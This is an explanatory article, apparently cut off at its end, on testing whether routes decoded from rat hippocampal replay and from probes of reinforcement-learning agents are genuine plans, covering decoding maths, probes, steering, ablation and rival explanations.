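# When a Decoded Future Path in an AI Agent Is a Plan: Tests Drawn from Replay Research

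## Replay in the rat brain, probes in networks, and what counts as a plan

Hippocampal replay is a brief burst of activity in the hippocampus, a brain structure that mammals need for memory and navigation. While the animal sits still or sleeps, cells that represent places fire in the order of those places along a path. Neuroscientists have recorded replay since the 1990s, mostly in rats, and with enough electrodes they can work out which path a burst traces. Sometimes it is a path the rat has not yet walked, from its current position to the food.

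Researchers can now do something similar with artificial neural networks. They can use the numbers inside a network that plays a puzzle game to decode moves it will make many steps later. In both cases, the result is a decoded route, which is a sequence of future places or moves read out of neural activity or a network's internals. A decoded route does not by itself show that the rat or network is planning, since a memory or a habit could be just as readable.

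Whether a decoded path is a plan matters for AI because a network that plans toward a learned goal can pursue it in situations its trainers never tried, and that goal may not be the one they intended. A network that has only a habit, even one a probe can decode, is less likely to find a new way to reach a wrong goal.

### A route that appears before the rat moves

The best-known case is *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals* (Pfeiffer and Foster, 2013). Four rats searched for liquid chocolate in a two-metre-square arena with 36 wells. On each trial, a rat had to find chocolate at an unpredictable well before it could collect more at a Home well, whose location stayed the same all day and changed overnight. The rats took quicker and shorter paths to the Home well than to the others, so they evidently remembered where it was.

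While a rat paused, its hippocampus produced bursts of activity lasting about a tenth of a second. When decoded, these bursts traced smooth paths of between 40 centimetres and two metres across the arena. When the rat was away from Home, the paths ended at the Home well more often than at any other well. They also matched the route the rat was about to take much better than the route it had taken to get there. This held even in the first 19 trials of the day, when each journey was a new combination of start and goal for the rat.

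Many specialists doubt that replay is planning, although it looks like it. Loren Frank, a neuroscientist quoted in the Simons Foundation's *Hippocampal Replay* (2021), said his group's tasks gave no evidence that replay contributes to behaviour from one trial to the next. He thought it more likely that replay updates a map of behaviours and outcomes, which another part of the brain could use later. The review *Awake replay* (2025) finds only marginal evidence that replay in waking rodents guides decisions as the animals make them. Mattar and Lengyel's *Planning in the brain* (2022), which covers a wider set of experiments, is more favourable to planning. It concludes that the brain does represent future states, in a way that fits planning a limited number of steps ahead, one path at a time. The dispute is over what the replayed routes are for, since nobody in it denies that they can be decoded.

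### From spikes to a path

A place cell is a hippocampal neuron that fires mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. While a rat runs about, experimenters count each cell's spikes (its electrical pulses) at every location to build a rate map, $f_i(x)$, which gives the average firing rate of cell $i$ at place $x$. Decoding uses these maps to estimate a place from the cells' spikes.

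Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018), in *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, describe the usual procedure. The experimenter cuts the recording into windows of about 10 milliseconds and works out, for each window, how probable every position is given the spikes in it. The calculation treats spike counts as Poisson (the standard description of random events with a known average rate), treats the cells as independent of one another at any given place, and favours no place in advance. Bayes' rule then gives

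$$P(x \mid n_1,\dots,n_N) \;\propto\; \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} f_i(x)^{\,n_i}\right) e^{-\tau \sum_i f_i(x)}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of spikes from cell $i$ and $\tau$ is the length of the window.

In a simple example with two cells and two places, one cell fires 20 times a second on the left and once a second on the right, and the other does the reverse. In a 20-millisecond window, the first cell fires once and the second stays silent. The rates add up to 21 in both places, so the exponential term cancels, and left is 20 times as probable as right, or about 95%. Real recordings use a hundred cells or more, and the experimenter decodes a series of windows to see whether the decoded position moves.

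The decoding formula always returns some position, even for noise, so experimenters check each path against shuffled data. They might, for example, assign each cell's spikes to another cell's place field, and they repeat the decoding at least a hundred times. A real event should trace a smoother path than nearly all of its shuffled copies. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues warn that some shuffles are too lenient and suggest requiring an event to pass several kinds. Pfeiffer and Foster used two kinds, and all 2,028 of their events passed both.

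Most replay occurs during sharp-wave ripples, which are short high-frequency events in the electrical signal around the electrodes. A ripple lasts roughly 40 to 120 milliseconds and oscillates at 140 to 250 cycles per second. Replay usually takes 100 to 300 milliseconds and traces a path about 20 times faster than the rat runs it. Many laboratories find replay by looking for ripples first, but replay can also occur without them. Widloski and Foster (2025), in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, searched for smooth decoded paths without requiring a ripple. About 20% of the replays they found had neither a ripple nor a burst of firing across the population, so blocking ripples does not block all replay.

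Replay that happens while the rat is awake, during a meal or a pause at a junction, is the kind that could guide a choice. But a burst that depicts a path is poor evidence on its own that the rat intends to take it. According to *The content of hippocampal "replay"* (Pfeiffer, 2018), awake replay can run forwards or backwards along a path, and backward replay can appear after a single run down a new track. Awake replay can also trace a path through a different enclosure that the rat visited earlier.

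### A maze with two routes

The remaining ideas are easier to explain with a small maze. Its goal can be moved, as in the chocolate experiment. It also offers a choice between a short and a long way round, as in the puzzle levels that Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) built by hand to test a network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

```
5   .  .  .  .  .
4   G  #  #  #  H
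3   .  #  #  #  .
2   .  #  #  #  .
1   .  .  S  .  .
```

    A  B  C  D  E
```

The corridor is a ring of 16 squares around a solid block. The agent starts at C1, marked S, and moves one square at a time. The goal is at either A4 (marked G) or E4 (marked H), and the experimenter can switch it. With the goal at A4, the left-hand route through B1, A1, A2 and A3 takes five moves and the right-hand route takes eleven. With the goal at E4, these lengths are reversed. The first step, to B1 or D1, shows which route the agent has started on.

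### Reading and changing a network's activations

A network's activations are the numbers its units compute as it processes an input, and they are analogous to firing rates in the brain. Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from a network's activations. A linear probe gives each possible answer $k$ a score, $l_k = w_k \cdot g$, where $g$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of learned weights, and picks the answer with the highest score. If a network has learned the two-route maze, a probe could predict for each square whether the agent will step onto it later and, if so, whether it will do so by moving up, down, left or right. With the goal at A4,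 it might give "left" for B1 and A1, "up" for A2, A3 and A4, and "never" for every other square. Together, these answers form a decoded route. With 32 activations and five possible answers, the probe has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to solve the maze by itself. As a check, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw picture of the board. If that probe had done equally well, the network's activations would have added nothing.

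Experimenters fit a place-cell decoder to the rat's current position, and they decode a future path only when they apply it to moments when the rat is still. Researchers train a probe, however, on the agent's future moves. The probe can therefore score well by using anything in the activations that correlates with those moves, including a fixed tendency to turn left.

To learn whether the agent uses the information a probe reads, the experimenter has to intervene by changing the activations and watching what the agent does. An ablation removes a component or sets it to zero. In the maze, the experimenter could zero the activations at A1, A2 and A3 from which the probe reads the left-hand route, then count how often the agent still reaches A4. If the agent does as well as before, it did not need those activations. If it fails, the interpretation is less certain, because the zeros may be unlike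 anything the network normally produces and may have disrupted it in some general way.

Steering adds a direction to the activations to push the network toward representing chosen content. Bush and colleagues use the probe's weights as that direction. They replace $g$ at a chosen square with $g + w_k$, which raises the probe's score for answer $k$ there. With the goal at A4, an experimenter could add the weights for "never" at B1 and for "right" at D1. If the agent then walks the eleven-move route, the same quantity that the probe reads has changed its behavior.

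In activation patching, the experimenter replaces activations from one run of a network with those from another. For example, the experimenter can record one run with the goal at A4 and one with the goal at E4, then copy one layer's activations from the E4 run into the A4 run. If the agent now turns right, although its input still shows a goal on the left, that layer carries whatever decides the turn. The copied values come from a real run of the network, so patching avoids some of the problems caused by setting activations to zero.

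### Planning without a planner

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by making actions that led to reward more likely. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division between model-based and model-free agents. A model-based agent learns how its environment behaves and uses that knowledge to plan, while a model-free agent learns by repeatedly associating actions with the rewards that follow. MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, is model-based and learns to predict how a game will unfold. We know that it plans because its programmers wrote a search procedure that uses those predictions to try out moves.

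A model-free agent has no such part. In the two-route maze, we would expect it to learn a pair of responses, "goal on the left, go left" and "goal on the right, go right", with nothing inside it resembling a path. Planning in such an agent would therefore be surprising but not contradictory, because "model-free" describes what the designers built in, and training may produce something they did not. The Sokoban network, introduced by Arthur Guez and colleagues in 2019, is a model-free design that runs its layers three times before each move. It solves more puzzles when made to wait before its first move, as a planner might, and Bush and colleagues conclude from its activations that it does plan.

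To make that claim they needed a definition that does not presuppose a built-in model. They treat a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and they count an agent as planning if it meets three conditions:

- it forms plans;
- it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
- those plans influence what it does.

The definition leaves open how the agent predicts consequences, and it stays close to the neuroscientists' own. As Bush and colleagues point out, Mattar and Lengyel define planning as choosing actions by how desirable their outcomes are. Kuperwajs and colleagues also require the agent to simulate the options and pick the one with the highest expected value. The looser definition suits rats and networks better, since either might still be planning when it plans badly.

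Experimenters decode places from replay, but this definition is about actions. The difference is small in a maze, because a sequence of neighbouring squares determines the moves between them. The modelling paper *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* removes the difference by defining a plan as a proposed sequence of both actions and states.

The definition covers planning at the moment of decision and deliberately excludes "background planning", in which an agent uses a model of the world during training to improve how it will act later. This exclusion matters for rats because *Awake replay* favours the view that replay does offline learning for later goal-directed behaviour. If that is right, replay is much closer to background planning, and a decoded replay would not count as a plan under this definition, however useful it was to the rat.

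### Four tests

Four tests help distinguish a plan from a route that can merely be decoded. This list compiles tests that neuroscientists and network researchers developed separately, and it is not an established protocol.

1. Prediction test: the decoded route forecasts the agent's later behaviour better than its past path or its usual habits do.
2. Goal-change test: when the experimenter moves the goal and leaves everything else alone, the decoded route changes to suit the new goal.
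3. Intervention test: when the experimenter removes or alters the decoded route, the agent's success suffers or its behaviour changes to match.
4. Readout test: the circuits that choose the agent's action take the decoded route as an input.

The prediction test comes from Pfeiffer and Foster, who measured the angle between each decoded path and the path the rat actually took before and after it. They also moved the Home well overnight, which provides an early goal-change test. Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026) ran a tighter goal-change test in *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, moving a goal along a straight track and back within one session. In the three seconds before the rats set off, the decoded sequences clustered near the new goal, then became less common there when the old goal returned.

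The intervention test comes from experiments that interrupt ripples, and their results are mixed. *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations* (Deceuninck and Kloosterman, 2024) reports a negative result. In networks, steering and ablation allow the same kind of test with much finer control.

The readout test has the least precedent in earlier research. It makes the third condition in the definition, that plans influence action, more specific by requiring researchers to identify the connection through which they do so. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* describes a model with such a connection, in which one level holds the plan and passes predictions down to another level, which issues motor commands. Frank's suggestion that some other brain area uses the replayed map later is, in effect, a proposal about readout.

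Prediction bears on whether the agent forms a plan, and intervention and readout bear on whether the plan influences action. The tests are weakest on evaluation. A route that changes with the goal is at least sensitive to where it leads, but an agent in the two-route maze could store both routes and look one up according to where the goal is. It would pass all four tests without predicting any consequences. To detect such an agent, the experimenter has to make the stored route fail, for instance by putting a wall at A2 while the goal is at A4. The wall blocks the five-move route, so an agent that evaluates its routes should switch to the eleven-move one before it walks into the wall.

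## What a decoded route may be if it is not a plan

Several explanations of hippocampal replay do not involve planning at the moment of choice. Replay may preserve memories or teach the rat values that it will use later. The way hippocampal cells excite one another and tire may also be enough to produce replay, whether or not it serves a purpose. Any of these could produce a decoded route that ends at the food, so an experimenter who wants to show planning has to find situations where planning would produce different results from these alternatives.

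### Preserving a memory

On the memory account, replay helps the brain remember a path by repeating it. Cells that fire in quick succession strengthen their connections, and the repetitions may also train the cortex to represent recent memories. If so, replay should favour paths that the animal might otherwise forget. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found this pattern in people. After participants got feedback on a choice, their replay was stronger for paths they had visited less often in the recent past.

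A plan would usually favour the path the animal takes next. But on a track with only one way to the food, the path to remember is also the path to take, so no recording there can show whether the animal is remembering or planning.

### Learning values ahead of time

In reinforcement learning, the value of an action is the total future reward an agent expects from it, with later rewards counting for less. An agent can improve its values while it rests, by going back over steps it remembers and updating each one. Antonov and Dayan (2025), in *Exploring replay*, build on an influential theory of this kind, which Mattar and Daw published in 2018. In its simplest form, each replayed step is one update:

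$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in place $s$, $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the place the action leads to, and $\gamma$ is a number below one that discounts later rewards. The theory is mainly about the order of the updates. The brain should first replay the step whose update will bring the most extra reward, and that amount is the product of two terms, gain and need:

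$$\text{Gain}(s,a) = \sum_{b} Q_{\text{new}}(s,b)\,\big[\pi_{\text{new}}(b \mid s) - \pi_{\text{old}}(b \mid s)\big]$$

$$\text{Need}(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{i}\, P(S_{t+i} = s)$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the probability of choosing each action, before and after the update. Gain therefore measures how much the update improves the rat's choices at $s$. Need is the number of times the rat expects to visit $s$, with sooner visits counting more.

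Suppose a rat in the two-route maze has just found food at A4 for the first time. All its values are still zero, and its next run will start from C1. If it replays the step from A3 up to A4, the value of "up" at A3 rises from 0 to 1. Before the replay, it would have gone up or down from A3 with equal probability. Assume it will now go up 90% of the time. The gain is then 1 × (0.9 − 0.5) + 0 × (0.1 − 0.5) = 0.4. If the need for A3 is 0.5, the priority of this step is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

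At first, the step from A2 to A3 has a priority of zero because A3 has no value yet. Once the rat has replayed the last step, A3 is worth 1, and "up" at A2 becomes worth 0.9 (with $\gamma$ at 0.9). The same shift in probabilities now gives a gain of 0.36. A2 is nearer the start, so we can set its need at 0.6, and the priority is then 0.216. The rat replays that step next, so replay runs backwards from the food.

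Before a run, need can dominate. It is highest for the squares the rat is about to enter, so the theory predicts forward sequences along the path the rat expects to take. Those sequences would match the rat's next run well, even if the updates did not affect it.

Mattar and Daw see planning and learning as one operation that the brain performs at different times. Under Bush and colleagues' definition, the timing matters. An update can be part of a plan if it happens while the rat pauses at C1 and it changes which way the rat turns. An update during an earlier rest is background planning. It leaves behind what Antonov and Dayan describe as a model-free policy, which the animal can follow without recalling anything. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* reports a relationship between people's offline replay and their later replanning, which is evidence for the second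 case.

Antonov and Dayan add a reason to replay routes that look unpromising. In one example, an agent chooses between an option known to yield a reward 51% of the time and an uncertain one that it expects to yield a reward 50% of the time. The original theory assigns the larger gain to the known option, but their version assigns it to the uncertain one, because trying it could reveal that it is better. A decoded route to a poor location might therefore prepare the animal to explore.

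### Reactivation by context

The value theory requires the brain to know what an update will achieve before making it. Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro (2026), in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, consider this implausible and propose a mechanism that does not use values. Their model, CMR-replay, adapts an established account of how people recall lists of words or other items.

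In CMR-replay each place is an item, and the context is a running blend of the places the animal has just passed through, with the latest weighing most. While the animal walks, the model links each item to the current context and each context to the current item. It forms these links faster for new or rewarding places. When the animal rests, the context of its resting place serves as a cue:

1. The cue makes some items more likely than others, and the model draws one at random according to those probabilities.
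2. The drawn item brings back its own context, which joins the blend.
3. The new blend is the cue for the next draw, which leaves out items already drawn.
4. At every step the sequence has a one in ten chance of ending, and it also ends if the model draws an item unrelated to the task.

Places that came close together on the walk have similar contexts, so the draws tend to follow the path. A rat resting at C1 before a run will mostly replay the path forwards, and a rat eating at A4 will mostly replay it backwards, as real rats do. Food strengthens the links of the place where the rat finds it, so sequences include that place more often. In about 0.5% of its replays, the model joins parts of two paths into one that the rat never walked.

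These results weaken two arguments that replay is planning. Replay of a rewarded place need not reflect a goal, and replay of a path the animal has never walked need not come from deliberate search. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* makes a similar point about value learning. In that model, replay depends only on the animal's experience and the maze's layout, yet it often produces the sequences that Mattar and Daw's theory ranks as best, especially early in learning.

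An experiment on a track with no choices could distinguish explanations of replay based on context from those based on value. If value governs replay, reward should not affect how often replay occurs there, because new information about reward cannot improve any decision and gain is therefore zero. CMR-replay predicts an effect, because reward still strengthens the links. Neither result would show whether the rat uses the replayed path. Zhou and colleagues favour the memory account but accept that decision-making systems could sometimes read out replay of this kind.

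### Samples from a world model

A generative model represents the hidden causes of what an animal senses and can produce new examples of its own. Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues (2026), in *The hippocampus as a generative model*, propose that the hippocampus works as such a model and that replay consists of the examples it produces. The brain could use these examples to explore possible futures before a decision, and also as training data.

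Nalluru and colleagues use the Helmholtz machine, an early neural network, to explain how a route could be used for training. In its wake phase, the network receives real input and infers the causes. In its sleep phase, it picks a cause, generates the input that cause would produce, and uses the pair to train its recognition of causes. For a rat, the generated input might be a walk through the maze to A4. The walk could be realistic, and even lead to the current goal, but serve only to improve the rat's sense of where it is.

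### Cells that tire

Mallory, Widloski and Foster (2025), in *The time course and organization of hippocampal replay*, found that timing strongly affects which path a rat replays. For three seconds after a rat stopped, its replays avoided the path it had just taken. Successive replays also avoided repeating one another, but for a shorter period. Later in the pause, the replays were mostly of past experience.

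They reproduced the avoidance with a continuous attractor model, a simulated network that holds a bump of activity at one position on a map. In such models, cells for neighbouring places excite each other, which keeps the bump together. Active cells gradually become less excitable, so the bump moves away from places whose cells have recently been active. This movement is the replay. *Dynamical modulation of hippocampal replay through firing rate adaptation* extends the idea by varying how much excitability falls, and its model produces replay that stays in one place, wanders or moves in long jumps.

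Fatigue in cells could make replay look like foresight. Suppose a rat running round the two-route maze arrives at C1 from D1. The cells for the right-hand side are fatigued, so replay goes left through B1 and A1. If the rat then carries on in the same direction, the replay will have predicted its path, even though the food played no part in selecting the replayed route.

To rule this out, the experimenter needs trials in which the rat is about to go back the way it came. *Self-avoidance dominates the selection of hippocampal replay*, a 2024 preprint of an earlier version of the same work, found that the future path usually predominated in early replays. When the past and future paths overlapped, however, early replays avoided both and depicted different trajectories. A plan for the next run should have shown the way back, so this finding is strong evidence against treating the earliest replays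 as plans.

This evidence is weaker for the rest of the pause. When the rat is about to retrace its steps, replay of its past path later in the pause is also replay of its future path. That later phase needs input from the medial entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring region, so fatigue does not explain everything the rats replayed. Fatigue also explains only how a sequence arises, and another part of the brain could still use it.

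### Does awake replay guide the next choice?

The review *Awake replay* found only marginal evidence that rodents use replay for immediate decisions. It favours offline learning instead and adds a second function, tagging, in which waking replay would mark certain memories for priority when the brain consolidates memories during sleep.

Some of the best evidence that replay serves planning comes from people. Wimmer and colleagues found that replay of possible future paths before a choice was stronger when planning was more beneficial. There would be no reason to expect this if replay only preserved memories. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* describes another human experiment, in which participants learned a loop of nine objects and then judged offers to travel part of it. Each object on the way added two points or subtracted one, depending on the offer, so the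 same stretch of the loop could be worth more or less. The brain recordings reflected step-by-step simulation while participants deliberated. Because both studies were in humans, neither contradicts a review of rodent research.

A rat experiment that Pfeiffer describes is harder to fit into the review's account. Rats received mild shocks at one end of a track. Afterwards they would stop short of the shock zone, replay the path into it, and then turn round. These replays would fail the prediction test, since the rats did the opposite of what was decoded. Yet an animal that imagines a path, expects a shock and turns back is evaluating consequences. The experiment did not show that the replay caused the turn, but it does show that a failed prediction test cannot rule out planning.

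### An agent that plans by construction

*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) describes an artificial agent that can simulate routes before it moves. The agent is a useful positive control, a case in which tests for planning should give a positive result.

The agent is a network of 100 recurrent units, which carry activity from one step to the next. It moves through a four-by-four grid whose edges wrap around, with walls and a hidden reward that change every 20 seconds. It has to reach the reward as many times as it can, restarting from a random square each time. At each step it can either move, which takes 400 milliseconds of simulated time, or perform a rollout, which takes 120 milliseconds.

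In a rollout, the agent simulates up to eight moves. It samples each move from its current policy and predicts the result with a model of the maze that it learned during training. The network then receives the simulated moves as extra input, along with a signal for whether they reached the goal. Jensen and colleagues trained five such agents for eight million episodes each and then froze their weights. Training covered about 3% of the possible mazes, so most test mazes were new to the agents.

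The trained agents used rollouts on about 30% of their steps. They did so most often at the start of a trial and far from the goal, where 94 people playing the same game also paused longest. Rollout use correlated only weakly with human thinking time, at 0.19, or 0.07 after controlling for distance to the goal.

The interventions are more informative:

- When Jensen and colleagues forced extra rollouts, the agents needed fewer moves to reach the goal, and the benefit continued up to at least 15 rollouts.
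- When they set the returning input to zero, the benefit was much weaker. Extra processing time therefore cannot explain most of it.
- When they banned rollouts, the agents collected less reward. Keeping the number of rollouts but shuffling their timing also reduced reward.

They also tested whether a rollout's outcome mattered by comparing one that reached the goal with one that did not, both starting from the same maze, position and internal state. The successful rollout made the agent more likely to take the first imagined move, and the unsuccessful one made it less likely. The weights were frozen, so this change was in the network's activity and was not slow learning. An agent that merely copied its latest imagined route would have become more likely to take the move in both cases.

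A planner should follow the routes that turn out well and avoid those that turn out badly, so averaging over both will make its rollouts look like poor predictions. The prediction test works better if it scores the two groups separately.

Jensen and colleagues tested this idea on recordings from rats, made over 37 sessions in a maze whose walls and Home well changed between sessions. They called a replay successful if it reached Home without crossing a wall. The rat's next step matched the replay's first step more often after successful replays than unsuccessful ones. The difference was not significant on trips to a well whose location the rat could not know.

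A planner would show that pattern, but so might a rat that had already decided to take the right path and then both replayed it and walked it. Jensen and colleagues therefore looked at pauses with at least three replays. Home became more over-represented over successive replays, clearly by the third (p = 0.009) and less certainly by the second (p = 0.068). This fits the idea that each replay improves the next. The same trend would appear if rats tended to stop replaying after a success, although an enforced delay before the next reward makes that less likely. The result is good evidence for planning in rats, but only an intervention could show that the replays caused the better choices.

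The artificial agent cannot fill that gap, because its designers guaranteed some of the resemblance between rollouts and replay by making rollouts spatial, fast and possible only when the agent is still. It does show that a network can use replay-like sequences to plan. The agent also needed these sequences less as training went on, and gradually shifted towards acting without a rollout.

### Rivals peculiar to networks

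A probe can also make a network appear to hold a route when the network has only a map of the best action in every square. With the goal at A4 in the two-route maze, such a map gives "left" at B1, but also at D1 and E1, where an agent starting from C1 has no reason to go. An experimenter can start at C1, follow the map's actions and write down the five-move route, but the network may never have put those moves together.

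To tell the difference, the experimenter can change the arrow at A2 to "down" while the agent is at C1. An agent that reads one arrow at a time will still turn left and go wrong only at A2. An agent that looks ahead along the arrows should find that the left route no longer works, and turn right. A network might instead recompute the whole map backwards from the goal before each move. That is closer to planning, and it is a serious possibility for the Sokoban networks.

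An even simpler possibility is that the decoded route reflects a stored habit. Suppose training used only the goals A4 and E4, and the agent learned to turn left for one and right for the other. In a ring, the first turn determines every later move, so a probe that detects the turn can predict five squares even if the network represents nothing beyond the next step. Such habits can be left over from earlier planning, as the shift in Jensen and colleagues' agents suggests. Moving the goal to a square it never occupied in training, such as D5, would reveal the habit.

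Finally, the probe may compute the route itself. Suppose the network computes each square's distance from the goal. A probe given the whole board could compare neighbouring distances and pick out the shortest path, even if the network never selected it. Training the same probe on the raw picture, as Bush and colleagues did, would not fully exclude this, because a path is easier to find from distances than from the picture. A small probe given only one square at a time is less able to compute a route.

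Ablation can mislead in this case, because the agent may well need the distances for something else and fail without them. Steering is a better test, because if the route exists only in the probe, the experimenter has nothing specific to rewrite in the agent.

### Which test rules out which rival

In the table, "fails" means that an agent of the kind described should fail the test. If a real agent passes, that explanation is not enough on its own.

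| Explanation of the decoded route | Prediction test | Goal-change test | Intervention test, during the pause before a choice | Readout test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory storage | Fails when past and future paths differ | Fails until the animal has visited the new goal | Fails | Fails |
| Offline value learning | Can pass | Can pass after a visit to the new goal | Fails, though later choices may suffer | Fails: action circuits use the values, not the route |
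| Context-driven reactivation | Can pass | Can pass after a rewarded visit | Fails unless another system reads the replay | Fails unless another system reads the replay |
| Samples used only for training | Can pass | Fails if sampling ignores the goal | Fails | Fails |
| Fatigue | Fails when the animal turns back | Fails | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| Map of best actions | Can pass | Can pass | Fails for changes to distant squares | Fails for distant squares |
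| Stored habit | Fails when behaviour departs from habit | Fails for goals absent from training | Fails | Fails |
| Probe that does the computing | Can pass | Can pass | Fails under steering | Fails |
| Retrieved, ready-made route | Can pass | Can pass | Can pass | Can pass |

If an experimenter blocks replay for days and the rat does worse, memory storage and value learning explain the result as well as planning does. To separate these explanations, the experimenter has to intervene in the pause before a single choice and see whether that choice changes.

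No column rules out the agent in the last row, which looks up a stored route. This agent passes even the intervention test, because it changes course if the experimenter swaps one stored route for the other. Context-driven replay could supply such routes if a decision-making system read them.

Jensen and colleagues' comparison suggests another test for evaluation, besides putting a wall at A2. The experimenter would leave the represented route unchanged and alter only the agent's prediction of where it ends. If the agent then becomes less willing to set off, it is taking the consequences into account. An agent that just executes whatever it retrieves would set off regardless.

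An agent can evaluate a route without comparing it with alternatives. If it retrieves the left-hand route, predicts that the wall will stop it and stays where it is, it meets Bush and colleagues' condition. The rats would also meet this condition if replay did make them turn back before the shock zone, though they might not meet Kuperwajs and colleagues' stricter definition.

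## Does the decoded route predict what the agent does next?

The prediction test is to decode a route and then check whether the agent follows it. Two groups ran this test on rats and reached opposite conclusions. The later experiment suggests how decoded routes could have matched the rats' paths in the earlier one without any planning, and the same thing can happen with a network.

### Decoded paths that match the next journey

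In their chocolate experiment, Pfeiffer and Foster recorded 103 to 250 hippocampal cells simultaneously and sorted the decoded paths by where the rat was at the time. The paths that occurred while the rat was away from Home matter most, because the rat then knew where its next reward was.

To compare a decoded path with a real one, the researchers drew rings around the rat, the first with a radius of 15 centimetres and each later one 2 centimetres wider. On each ring they measured the angle between the points where the two paths crossed it. An angle of zero means that both paths head the same way. They did this for the path the rat took next and for the path by which it had arrived. Away from Home, the angles to the future path clustered around zero, and the angles to the past path varied much more. The p-value for the difference was below 10⁻³⁰, but the calculation treats the events as independent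 even though they all came from four rats.

Several simpler explanations failed. The rats did not tend to face the way they were about to go, so replay did not just reflect what lay in front of them. Wells where they had spent more time than at Home did not get extra replay. The random well where a rat had last eaten did not either, so a single recent reward was not enough to cause it.

Sometimes a rat left a random well and went somewhere other than Home. The decoded paths matched these trips too, and they featured Home less than the paths decoded before trips to Home (p = 0.0096). A fixed memory of the Home well would not change from one trip to the next, so this difference is the experiment's most direct evidence that replay tracks individual decisions. Pfeiffer told the Simons Foundation that a rat is more likely to follow the replay even when it "in theory" wants to go Home. He also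 said that he and Foster could not show that the replay caused the choice.

The main comparison is less decisive than its p-value makes it look. If replay only avoided the path just taken, as it would if tired cells were the cause, it would also resemble the future path more than the past one. Pfeiffer and Foster compared their events with 2,000 others, taken from across the sessions and moved to the rat's position. This controls for the general shape of replay but not for a standing tendency to replay Home.

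### A maze that separates the past, the goal and the choice

Anna Gillespie, Loren Frank and colleagues built a maze to tell these possibilities apart and published their results in 2021. Frank told the Simons Foundation that he had expected them to support planning.

Four rats ran in a maze with a central box and eight arms. A rat began each trial at a home port, then held its nose in one of two central ports, picked at random, for 2 to 20 seconds before choosing an arm. One arm, the goal, gave a large reward and the other seven gave nothing. Once the rat had earned 4 to 15 rewards there, the goal moved without warning and the rat had to search again. The pauses in the box left plenty of time for replay before each choice. Because the goal moved, the arm the rat had just visited, the arm it was about to visit and the previous goal were often three different arms.

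While the rats were searching for the new goal, about 20% of their replays of distant places before a choice showed the previous goal, compared with 12.5% expected by chance among eight arms. The arm a rat was about to enter appeared slightly more often than chance in two rats, but not in the other two. The arm a rat had just visited appeared less often than chance. This pattern hardly changed once the rats had found the new goal and were returning to it reliably. They still replayed the previous goal more than any other arm long after they had stopped going there.

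An average can hide a link on individual trials, so Gillespie's group also looked at errors, in which a rat that had already found the goal went to a different arm. If rats use replay to choose, they should replay the goal less before an error. Three of the rats replayed it about equally often before correct choices and errors, and the fourth replayed it more before errors. A statistical model given the number of replays of the past, future, current-goal and previous-goal arms on each trial could barely distinguish correct trials from errors. The pattern was the same when the group used only the last replay before the choice, or only replays that ran outwards along an arm. Replaying the previous goal made the rats neither more nor less likely to return to it.

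### How a familiar goal creates a match

In the eight-arm maze, rats replayed the current goal more often as they collected more rewards there, and this replay was consistently above chance only after about five rewards. Pfeiffer and Foster's rats got a reward at the Home well on every trial, so they would have come to replay Home often. They also went there often, but neither the replay nor the visits needed to cause the other. Gillespie's group added that a bias against replaying the path just taken could explain why replay resembled the future path more than the past one.

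A worked example shows how large a match this can produce. Suppose a rat in an eight-arm maze visits the goal arm on 80% of trials. Before each choice it replays one arm, which is the goal on 50% of trials regardless of what the rat is about to do. Over 100 trials, the counts are:

| | Rat visits the goal | Rat visits another arm |
|---|---|---|
| Replay shows the goal | 40 | 10 |
| Replay shows another arm | 40 | 10 |

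Replay matches the next visit on at least 40 of the 100 trials, more than three times the 12.5% expected from random guessing. But the rat goes to the goal after 80% of the replays that show it and after 80% of those that do not, so the replay carries no information about any single choice. An experimenter who ignored the recording and guessed the goal every time would be right on 80 trials.

Now suppose that replay does track the choice. It shows the goal on 60% of the trials when the rat is about to go there and on 10% of the trials when it is about to go elsewhere:

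| | Rat visits the goal | Rat visits another arm |
|---|---|---|
| Replay shows the goal | 48 | 2 |
| Replay shows another arm | 32 | 18 |

The rat still visits the goal 80 times, and replay still shows the goal 50 times. The number of matches at the goal has risen only from 40 to 48, but the rat now goes to the goal after 96% of the replays that show it and after 64% of the others.

The raw number of matches is therefore a poor score, and 12.5% is the wrong baseline. A better baseline is the number of matches that remain after shuffling the replays among trials with the same goal. Shuffling breaks the link between replays and visits without changing how often the rat visits each arm or how often each arm appears in replay.

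Gillespie's explanation does not account for everything that Pfeiffer and Foster found. Rewards at Home should have produced replay of Home before every trip, but the rats replayed Home less before trips to other places. In the Simons Foundation article, Frank suggests as a working hypothesis that replay on those trips may have reactivated an older goal and perhaps biased the rat towards it. Replay would then still influence the next choice, even if it was not itself a plan. The two tasks also differed in many ways, and György Buzsáki, one of the discoverers of forward replay in waking rats, warned in the same article that minor changes to an experiment can change hippocampal activity enormously.

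### Choices with no favourite

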